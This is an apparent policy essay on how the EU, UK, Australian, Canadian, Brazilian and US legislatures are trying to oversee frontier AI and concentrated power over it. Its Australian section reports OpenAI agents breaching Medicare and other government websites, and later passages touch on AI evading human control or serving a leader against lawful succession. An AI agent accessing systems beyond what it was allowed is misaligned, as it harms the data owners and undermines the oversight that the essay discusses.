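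The EU's AI Act requires most developers that sell a general-purpose model in the EU to document it, have a policy for following EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

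Systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so the term could cover concentrated power. In practice, many large developers follow a voluntary code under which they always examine four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Of these, only manipulation comes close to a concern about who holds power.

National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, but the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. A few models are sold in all 27 countries and few officials know how to test them, so a single regulator makes sense. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine a model and tell its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, though the developer can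 challenge the fine in the EU's courts. These rules apply mainly to models on the EU market, so they might not have covered the internal research model behind the Hugging Face attack.

The European Parliament has no vote on an order against a particular company, but it can block a Commission change to the compute threshold on its own. It has three months to do so and needs a majority of all its members. The member states' governments can also block the change. Congress lost this kind of veto in *INS v. Chadha*, so an American official who raised the FRONTIER Act's threshold would face no such vote.

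This veto does not help when the Commission does nothing. If the Commission ignored a dangerous American model to avoid a trade dispute with Washington, members could question the responsible commissioner but could not order an investigation. The Parliament can dismiss the Commission only as a whole, which is too drastic for a disagreement about one model.

The Parliament also has little power to make companies cooperate. In 2024, it took away the entry passes of Amazon's lobbyists after the company declined to attend hearings about conditions in its warehouses.

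Members of the European Parliament tried to restrain governments in 2023 by voting for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places. National governments wanted their police to have it, and the final AI Act allows it for certain serious crimes and threats, normally with approval from a court or independent authority. The Act also exempts AI used only for military, defense or national security purposes, so it covers few of the government uses that worry Forethought most.

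The Parliament and the governments can agree more easily on dependence on foreign companies. In a resolution on technological sovereignty, the Parliament cited an estimate that the EU relies on other countries for over 80 percent of its digital products, services and infrastructure. More European cloud companies would reduce that dependence, but they could become just as powerful at home.

### Britain's promised bill

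Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. The government had still not introduced a bill by December 2025, a delay criticised in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). When a member of the Lords asked about AI legislation in July 2026, the minister pointed to a "regulation for growth" bill, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

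Campaigners have done much to get the UK Parliament to discuss superintelligence. ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns AI could cause human extinction, wants the government to formally recognize superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 125 lawmakers support its campaign, led by Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords. PauseAI UK (2026), another campaign group, coordinated a letter from over 60 politicians about AI companies' voluntary safety commitments. It also helped organize a December 2025 debate in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs can discuss a subject but not vote on it (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025).

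The Lords then discussed superintelligence four times in less than four weeks. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, asked about a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, that autonomous systems "may evade human oversight and control" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked how the government would regulate superintelligence and, three days later, whether it would propose an international moratorium. He thanked ControlAI for supporting him (Parallel Parliament, 2026). When Berger asked on 3 February when superintelligence might arrive, Lord Leong, for the government, said some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030. He promised to legislate "where necessary" without stifling innovation (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

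ControlAI also wrote a bill, which Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented in the Commons on 8 September. The bill would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain, with fines or prison for offenders, and require the government to seek a global ban. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government would not support the bill but was considering narrower measures on national security risks.

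Sobel's bill defines superintelligence by its threat to the state, covering systems that could seriously damage national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". An obedient system might meet that definition if its owner could use it to overpower the government. The bill might therefore prevent a coup by the head of an AI company, although Sobel's speech concerned a system "under no one's command". It would do less to prevent a coup by a prime minister, because the government would presumably hold the monitoring and control powers the bill establishes.

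### What the British committees want

Six days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, called for a broad AI law. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* says British regulators cannot test an AI system before release or block one that poses an unacceptable risk. The committee wants an independent body that could do both, and could order a company to withdraw a system already on sale. It also wants a ban on developing very powerful AI that may be able to evade human control, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

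The committee also looked at how governments use AI. In November 2025, according to Computer Weekly, it heard that ministers' deregulatory approach could further disenfranchise the public. Its recommendations on automated decisions would apply to public bodies as well as companies. The committee says that a "human in the loop" is not enough, and that people need enough information to challenge a decision effectively. These recommendations would not stop a government from secretly directing its AI against political opponents.

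In November 2026 the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee wrote that decisions about acceptable risks "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", whereas the human rights committee had emphasized independence from ministers. Ministers can explain a difficult decision to voters in a way that a regulator cannot. But they may also protect a company whose investment they want, which is a good reason to let an independent body judge individual models.

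Britain's Parliament was concerned about market power before it became interested in superintelligence more recently. In a 2024 report on large language models, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned that a few companies could take control of the AI market and that Britain could come to depend on foreign technology. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, said the history of the internet showed the danger of "market dominance by a small group of companies", as quoted by Verdict.

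Ministers have responded with new programs but no AI bill. Narayan, the minister for AI, told the business committee's chair that he was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan 2026). On 12 October he announced plans for responding to harmful AI agents and said the government might amend a cybersecurity bill so that companies report near misses. The deadline for answering the human rights committee passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

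Narayan's statement also showed how much Britain depends on foreign goodwill. The government's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, but no law entitles it to see a model. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told MPs that ministers had spent weeks talking to AI companies and the U.S. government to keep Britain's access to the strongest models before release. Parliament could require access as a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might then launch elsewhere.

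On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons committees, that AI was at a tipping point. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he said its future must be "shaped by elected governments serving the public". He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" that keeps humans in control of AI. An AI task force already reports directly to him, and he will chair a new cabinet committee on the subject. These arrangements bring more of the decisions close to the prime minister, and Parliament has been promised updates.

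### Australia questions OpenAI

Australia's Parliament set up a joint committee on AI on 20 August 2026, without knowing that an OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of the breach in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it sent an email to a publicly available address (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*).

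The committee held a hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman declined to attend, but OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew in from the United States and apologized. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey of the governing Labor Party, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". OpenAI's agents had reached data on at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known if his company had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

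Members also asked why OpenAI had not called a minister. Kwon said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. He said the company would in future notify victims even before it fully understood an incident. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, the week before, OpenAI had alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

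An Australian committee can summon witnesses in Australia but has no practical way to force one to come from San Francisco. OpenAI presumably cooperated because it wants customers and influence in Australia. The Australian government, in turn, wants investment from American AI companies, which makes it harder to threaten them. Still, the committee got a senior executive to answer questions in person less than two weeks after the prime minister revealed the breaches. House Democrats' August letter to OpenAI had achieved less, although the company is based in the United States.

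OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating themselves, and the committee could not easily check what they told it. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents. Anthropic said it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site.

Australia's government is considering requiring companies to report AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and Kwon said OpenAI would support this. Such a law would depend on companies noticing what their agents had done. The government could rely less on companies by monitoring its own websites better, which it can do without OpenAI's consent.

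### Canada's inquiries

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a government bill from 2022, would have let a minister order a company to stop using a high-impact AI system that created a serious risk of imminent harm. The official responsible for enforcing the act would have worked in the industry minister's department. Witnesses in Parliament objected that the minister would be promoting the AI industry while regulating it. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended.

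Canada's House of Commons ethics committee resumed its study of AI in January 2026 by hearing from Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded AI Governance and Safety Canada. According to openparliament.ca, its witnesses on 2 February included the federal privacy commissioner, the Montreal computer scientist David Krueger, and Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The institute, an American nonprofit, organized a public statement in 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it.

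Three days later the committee heard from Evan Solomon, the minister for AI (Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2026). The House's rules give the post of committee chair to the official opposition, so the chair, John Brassard, is a Conservative. A minister therefore cannot rely on a friendly chair to end awkward questions, though the chair cannot make the government introduce a bill.

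Canada's industry committee finished hearings in June on AI in Canadian industry, including autonomous weapons and public trust, according to Giuliani (2026). A Senate committee must report by 31 December on subjects that include data governance and "sovereignty". People who use that word are usually worried that foreign companies, and through them foreign governments, control their country's data and computers. Canadians have a particular reason to worry because the United States is their neighbor and home to most frontier developers.

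### Brazil's Senate

Brazil elects its president separately from Congress, as the United States does, and its presidents usually depend on a coalition of parties. In December 2024 the Brazilian Senate passed an AI bill by Rodrigo Pacheco, then its president, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The bill would restrict the government as well as companies. For example, it would stop public authorities from ranking citizens by their behavior to decide who gets public services, and it would limit live biometric identification in public places.

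Brazilian legislators have less freedom to design a regulator. Under the constitution, only the president can propose a law creating a new executive agency, and the Senate's bill gives the main coordinating role to the existing data protection authority. Senators can more easily limit what the executive does with AI than create a new body to supervise it.

### Why members rarely warn about their own prime minister

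Foreign control gets more attention in countries with few frontier developers. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner. If OpenAI objected to a British law, it could stop selling in Britain and continue its research in California. This helps explain why British politicians keep returning to international agreements. Britain has expertise to offer other governments, since its AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

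Parliamentary government probably helps explain why few members warn about their own country's leader. A prime minister usually commands a majority in the lower house and appoints ministers from it. A member of that majority who warns that the prime minister might misuse AI may lose a chance at promotion. Opposition members can speak more freely, but they hope to have the same powers after the next election.

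Members of the governing party can criticize their own government on safety. Seven of the 11 members of Britain's business committee belong to Labour, and the committee reported that the Labour government lacked basic powers over AI. MPs have elected most committee chairs by secret ballot since 2010, which makes the chairs less dependent on party leaders. But the government controls most of the time for debating bills, so ministers can ignore a good report.

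The rules also make it easier for some governments to take new powers over AI than for others.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passing an AI law | A House majority, usually 60 senators, and the president's signature | A Commons majority; the Lords can delay most bills for about a year | A Commission proposal, then approval by the Parliament and the member states' governments |
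| Blocking a rule that the executive changes | A new law or joint resolution, usually over a veto | Often a vote in either House, though the Commons last rejected a ministerial rule in 1979 | For some changes, such as the compute threshold, a vote by the Parliament or the governments |
| Removing the head of the executive early | A House majority and two-thirds of the Senate | A Commons majority, or pressure from the prime minister's own party | Two-thirds of the votes in the Parliament, which removes the whole Commission |

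A British prime minister who wanted the power to stop dangerous AI models could get it quickly. The Coronavirus Act became law in March 2020, six days after ministers introduced it. In a crisis, the same procedure would let a government rush through a loosely worded AI law, which British courts could not strike down. If the law let ministers change which models it covered, the Commons would be unlikely to block the changes.

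O'Keefe's proposal to require a separate law for each sensitive government AI system would also be a weaker check in Britain. A government with a secure majority could approve a system without any opposition votes, and could repeal any rule requiring a larger one. A parliament that wanted a stronger check could have an independent body decide first, so that ministers would at least have to overrule it publicly.

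Parliamentary systems make it easier to remove a leader. Conservative MPs forced out two British prime ministers in 2022, while the U.S. Senate has never convicted a president. But removal works only if officials and soldiers start obeying the successor. If AI systems did much of their work and were loyal to the prime minister personally, a vote of no confidence might not be enough to transfer power. Parliament could require the government's AI to obey whoever lawfully holds the office, and have outsiders test that it would obey a successor.

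## Why has Congress enacted so little on who controls advanced AI?

Congress has passed several laws about AI, but none determines who may build, stop or command the strongest systems. People blame the Senate's rules, the president, rival committees, disagreement about the remedy, or the companies' money. President Trump's opposition was probably the main reason in 2025 and 2026. It cannot be the only reason, because Congress passed no such law under President Biden either, although he wanted legislation.

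### What has become law

These federal statutes come closest to the subject.

| Law | What it does | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National AI Initiative Act, January 2021 | Coordinates federal AI research | Who may develop or use AI |
| 2024 defense policy law, December 2023 | Makes the Pentagon tell Congress within 30 days if it changes its directive on autonomous weapons | What the directive must say |
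| 2025 defense policy law, December 2024 | Requires yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons, and states a policy that AI should not weaken human control of nuclear weapons | Which weapons the Pentagon may approve |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, May 2025 | Bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes | Everything about who controls the models |
| 2026 defense policy law, December 2025 | Sets up a Pentagon committee to study artificial general intelligence | What the Pentagon does with the findings |

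The defense laws mostly require officials to tell Congress what they are doing, but leave them free to do it. None of the bills to stop, license or break up frontier developers has passed either chamber.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act shows that Congress can legislate on AI when it wants to. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar wrote it, the Senate passed it without objection, the House approved it by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it. But the act dealt with a narrow harm that almost nobody defends. In September 2026 the same two senators tried to write a bill on frontier models and could not agree.

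### The Senate's rules and the calendar

When the September talks began, the House had one week left before a recess that lasted until after the election. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and several AI company leaders had called for a slower pace, but House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should not rush. The Senate stayed a little longer, but John Barrasso of Wyoming, its second-ranking Republican, saw no solution ready for a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI in depth at that week's policy lunch (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

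On 16 September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act. Unanimous consent is fast, but a single senator can block it by objecting. The bill would require a kill switch on advanced models and let the company decide when to use it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that such an open-ended rule could cover search engines and software that analyzes prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy refused because he thought another study could mean more delay.

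Kennedy had tried this route because he thought the ordinary one was unavailable. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes him as saying that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress.

The 60-vote rule affected the talks, although it did not directly defeat any of these bills, since none got far enough for a vote on ending debate. Republicans had a majority on the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, and could have approved a bill by themselves. A purely Republican bill would have failed on the Senate floor, however, so there was little point in approving one. Cruz told Everett and Gold at the end of the month that he was frustrated, but that without bipartisan agreement any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session.

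Still, the Senate can reach 60 votes when enough members want something. Solender lists the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws of 2021 and 2022, which all passed with support from both parties. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from some of the costs of data centers. The same rules and calendar applied to AI safety, but it had no bill that 60 senators were prepared to support.

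### The president's opposition

On 14 September Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX". He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already had tremendous power over the companies. This would probably add to worries about concentrated power, since it makes one person the only check.

Reuters took Trump's posts to mean that he would not sign a bill with new rules, and said the Senate proposal was unlikely to become law even if Congress approved it (Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026)). The threat of a veto can be enough to stop a bill, because leaders have limited floor time and members of the president's party gain nothing from a difficult vote on a bill he will reject. The day after Trump's posts, Johnson said that AI companies "can self-police".

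Not every Republican followed him. John Thune, the majority leader, was negotiating the Senate bill and said Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without losing the AI race. Thom Tillis, who was retiring and had less to fear from Trump, rejected the word "hoax". But Thune was unsure whether his own bill would get "any traction", even though he schedules the Senate's votes.

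The White House has supported some AI legislation. In March 2026 it published a framework asking Congress to override state AI laws, create no new regulator and limit developers' liability. *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, 2026) calls the framework a "power grab". The law Trump wanted would have restrained the states more than it restrained him or the companies.

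The years before Trump returned to office are the best test of how much his opposition matters. Biden's administration asked Congress for AI policies after his executive order of 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, set up a bipartisan working group, and its 2024 report recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and on safeguards. Thune and Klobuchar got an earlier version of their bill through committee in that Congress, but the Senate never voted on it, even though no president was threatening a veto. But the danger seemed more remote then, because AI agents had not yet broken into anyone's servers, so the same Senate might have acted in 2026 under a different president.

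### Which committee should handle AI?

AI affects weapons, jobs, trade, power plants and children, so a dozen committees can claim part of it. After the election, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked the two candidates for Democratic leader to support a select committee on AI, and withheld his endorsement while he waited. He thought Democrats had made too little progress since forming their working group. According to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, Chris Van Hollen backed the idea and wanted a joint committee. Ron Wyden, who is about to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics first. Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense".

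Schumer won the leadership vote on 1 December and has not stated his position. In the House, Ted Lieu has privately asked Democratic leaders for a select committee. Some incoming chairs oppose the idea.

This rivalry could slow the next Congress, but it explains little about the present one, because Cruz's committee was in charge of the Senate talks and they still stalled. A select committee might not help much. Such committees, like the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, can usually investigate and hold hearings but cannot send a bill to the floor.

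Johnson's decision not to revive the House's AI task force may have done more damage, because the task force had given members of both parties a place to work on the subject together. Democrats set up their own commission in December 2025, as MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts* describes, and it has no Republican members.

### Members who agree about the danger

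On 15 September Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, both appeared at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington. They can probably agree that a few companies have too much power, but they seem much less likely to agree on a federal agency to deal with it.

Members of Congress who take the danger seriously disagree about fairly basic questions. Kennedy wants companies to hold the kill switch, and Lieu wants the Secretary of Homeland Security to be able to order its use. Lori Trahan said her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department "out in the open", rather than inside the national security apparatus. Sanders and Pramila Jayapal would make developers get the government's permission, but Tillis thinks the industry should first work out its own rules, some of which Congress could then write into law.

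Federal policymakers also disagree about liability and state laws. A bill by Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking, and Trahan has a bill with a similar aim. The White House framework warned Congress against "open-ended liability", at least in its section on children. Maria Cantwell opposes overriding state laws with a weak federal standard, while many Republicans see an override as the main reason to pass a federal law.

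No proposal had close to majority support. The FRONTIER Act, which had more attention than most, had 11 co-sponsors by 18 November, and a bill usually needs about 218 votes to pass the House.

But members often disagree at this stage, and they usually settle when they have a deadline. Supporters and opponents of chip export controls argued for more than a year, then reached a deal in early December because the annual defense bill was about to be finished. The frontier bills had no similar deadline to force a decision. Disagreement was an obstacle in September, and the president's attitude made it worse by giving negotiators less reason to make painful concessions.

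### Money from AI companies

Companies must report what they spend on lobbying Congress, but each report gives a single total for all subjects. Meta reported about $24 million for 2024, covering subjects including children's safety and taxes, and nobody can tell from that figure how much it spent on frontier AI.

Election spending is easier to see. In 2026, two networks of super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts) fought over AI, and AI money funds both. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports the amounts raised, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the spending and results.

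| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
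| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races then uncalled | 10 of 17 |

On these numbers, the industry's network won 85 percent of its races and the safety network won 59 percent. The gap mostly reflects which candidates they chose. Leading the Future gave to many people in safe seats who would have won anyway, and it lost most of its competitive races, according to WIRED's reporting as relayed in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Its losing candidates included Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

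The most cited race is also ambiguous. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost his Democratic primary in June. Politicians could easily conclude from his loss that regulating AI is politically dangerous, even though Public First outspent Leading the Future.

Spending is generally correlated with winning elections. CBS News' *Conservative donors injected record cash into the midterms* cites a 2024 study of thousands of House races that found a significant relationship between the two. But donors also like to back likely winners, which would produce the same pattern even if money had no effect.

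The networks may have had more effect on members of Congress who never became targets. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, believes Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into keeping quiet. If that worked, lawmakers would have held back bills, which election results cannot show. The networks became more cautious as voters turned against data centers. The Intercept found that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races (HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

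Donors can also seek influence over the people who write a party's policy. A review by The Lever, republished by Truthout as *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*, found that AI donors gave unusually large support to the five members of the House Democrats' AI commission. For example, the investor Ron Conway, a backer of Leading the Future, and his wife gave $44,000 to Zoe Lofgren's fundraising committee. Leading the Future also endorsed Josh Gottheimer, who had no primary opponent. Yet Gottheimer later announced a bill on rogue agents, and Lieu, another member of the commission, sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that another member, Valerie Foushee, got more than $1.6 million of help from the safety side.

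The companies influence particular bills. Nvidia, with the White House's support, lobbied against a chip measure that negotiators then dropped from the 2026 defense bill. But the companies do not seem to control Congress, since their leaders' calls for a slowdown in September achieved little. Perhaps those calls were easy to make because the companies had not committed themselves to any bill. Bores accused OpenAI of claiming to have supported bills it had lobbied against.

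### What voters were angry about

In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on data security and AI safety in place "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" (quoted in Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). But the question did not cover who should control AI, and people could agree with it whether they were worried about leaked medical records or a coup.

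In NBC's exit poll in November 2026, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centers crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a major factor. Because the question combined the two, the results don't distinguish voters who fear superintelligence from those who dislike data center noise. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, attribute the same percentages to data centers alone. They add that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher.

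Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* helps to separate these motives. Its authors surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults in August 2026. Sixty-five percent opposed data centers in their communities, and the researchers asked for reasons in people's own words:

- 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment;
- 15 percent mentioned noise and other effects on their quality of life;
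- 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry;
- 10 percent mentioned utility costs.

Respondents mentioned electricity bills less often than politicians' speeches might suggest. But the third group, the only one that might have been worried about who controls AI, was only about one respondent in eight, and some of them probably just thought the technology was unreliable. However, people may worry about control without mentioning it when asked about a building.

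Greg Casar called the election an early tremor of "a much bigger AI earthquake". He may be right, but the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were also angry about prices and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes. In a Marquette poll of Wisconsin voters, data centers ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy (The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*).

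What voters notice helps to explain what Congress did. They can see an electricity bill or a construction site, and the measure that got 73 Senate votes dealt with those. Few would notice whether Congress had decided who may suspend a frontier model, so members risked little politically by leaving that undecided.

### What the election changes

By 1 December Democrats had won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. From 3 January the Democrats will choose the committee chairs, issue subpoenas and decide which bills get a vote. Cantwell is in line to chair Senate Commerce, and Lofgren is set to chair House Science. Lofgren names AI as one of her priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*.

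The new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, and Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's 2024 AI act. But Klobuchar, the main Democratic negotiator, will leave the talks because Minnesota elected her governor.

If every Democrat votes for an AI bill, the party will be able to pass it in the House without Republican help, but will still need that help elsewhere.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
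| --- | --- | --- |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 31 |

Winning over four Republican senators looks achievable. Hawley already has a testing bill, Kennedy wants a kill switch, and Cruz hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk. Democrats could also abolish the filibuster by majority vote, but that would gain them little while Trump can veto what they pass.

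Overriding him would be much harder. The most likely way to do it is to put the measure in the annual defense bill, which is how most of the laws in the first table passed. In December 2020 Trump vetoed that year's defense bill for reasons unrelated to AI. Congress overrode him, and the National AI Initiative Act became law as part of the bill. A measure on frontier models might survive a veto in the same way if enough Republicans wanted the rest of the bill, but Trump could press them to remove the measure before the final vote.

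A majority can also make a party less willing to compromise. Politico has reported that Trahan may advance her revised FRONTIER Act without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author. That would probably please Democrats who dislike the override of state laws, but an AI bill with only Democratic sponsors would have trouble winning 60 votes in the Senate, let alone 67.

Another serious incident could matter more than this arithmetic. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) says a major AI-enabled cyberattack could speed up legislation and give members more room to pass drastic rules.

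### Was Congress right to wait?

Some people think Congress did well to pass so little. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) argues that legislators who go after their preferred villains overlook how much people could gain from AI. Its example is Hawley's GUARD Act, which would keep minors away from AI companions and has support from both parties. To obey it, companies would have to check every user's age, perhaps with identity documents, and people would lose the ability to talk to a chatbot anonymously.

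Mistakes in federal law also tend to last, because amending a law requires the same 60 Senate votes and presidential signature as passing one. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act with a milder one within two years, which Congress would find harder to do. MacCleery, however, blames Colorado's change on industry lobbying rather than a mistake in the original act.

Concern about concentrated power is another argument for waiting. In 2023 Richard Blumenthal wanted an agency to license high-risk AI development. If Congress had created it then, Trump would have inherited it in 2025, and after the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision he could probably have fired its head. His administration, which blacklisted Anthropic over two contract terms, might have been able to refuse the company a license.

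The executive branch acted while Congress waited, as when Howard Lutnick issued an order against Anthropic in June. Without rules from Congress, officials use the powers they already have, often with fewer safeguards than a new law would include.

Congress therefore has strong reasons to hold off on a licensing agency or detailed rules about how to build models, which could be wrong and hard to undo. It has weaker reasons to hold off on a duty to report serious incidents or to give reasons for stopping a model. Those duties would be relatively light, and they would give members better evidence when they wrote stricter rules. Congress could also make the first rules expire after three years, although companies that disliked them might just wait them out.
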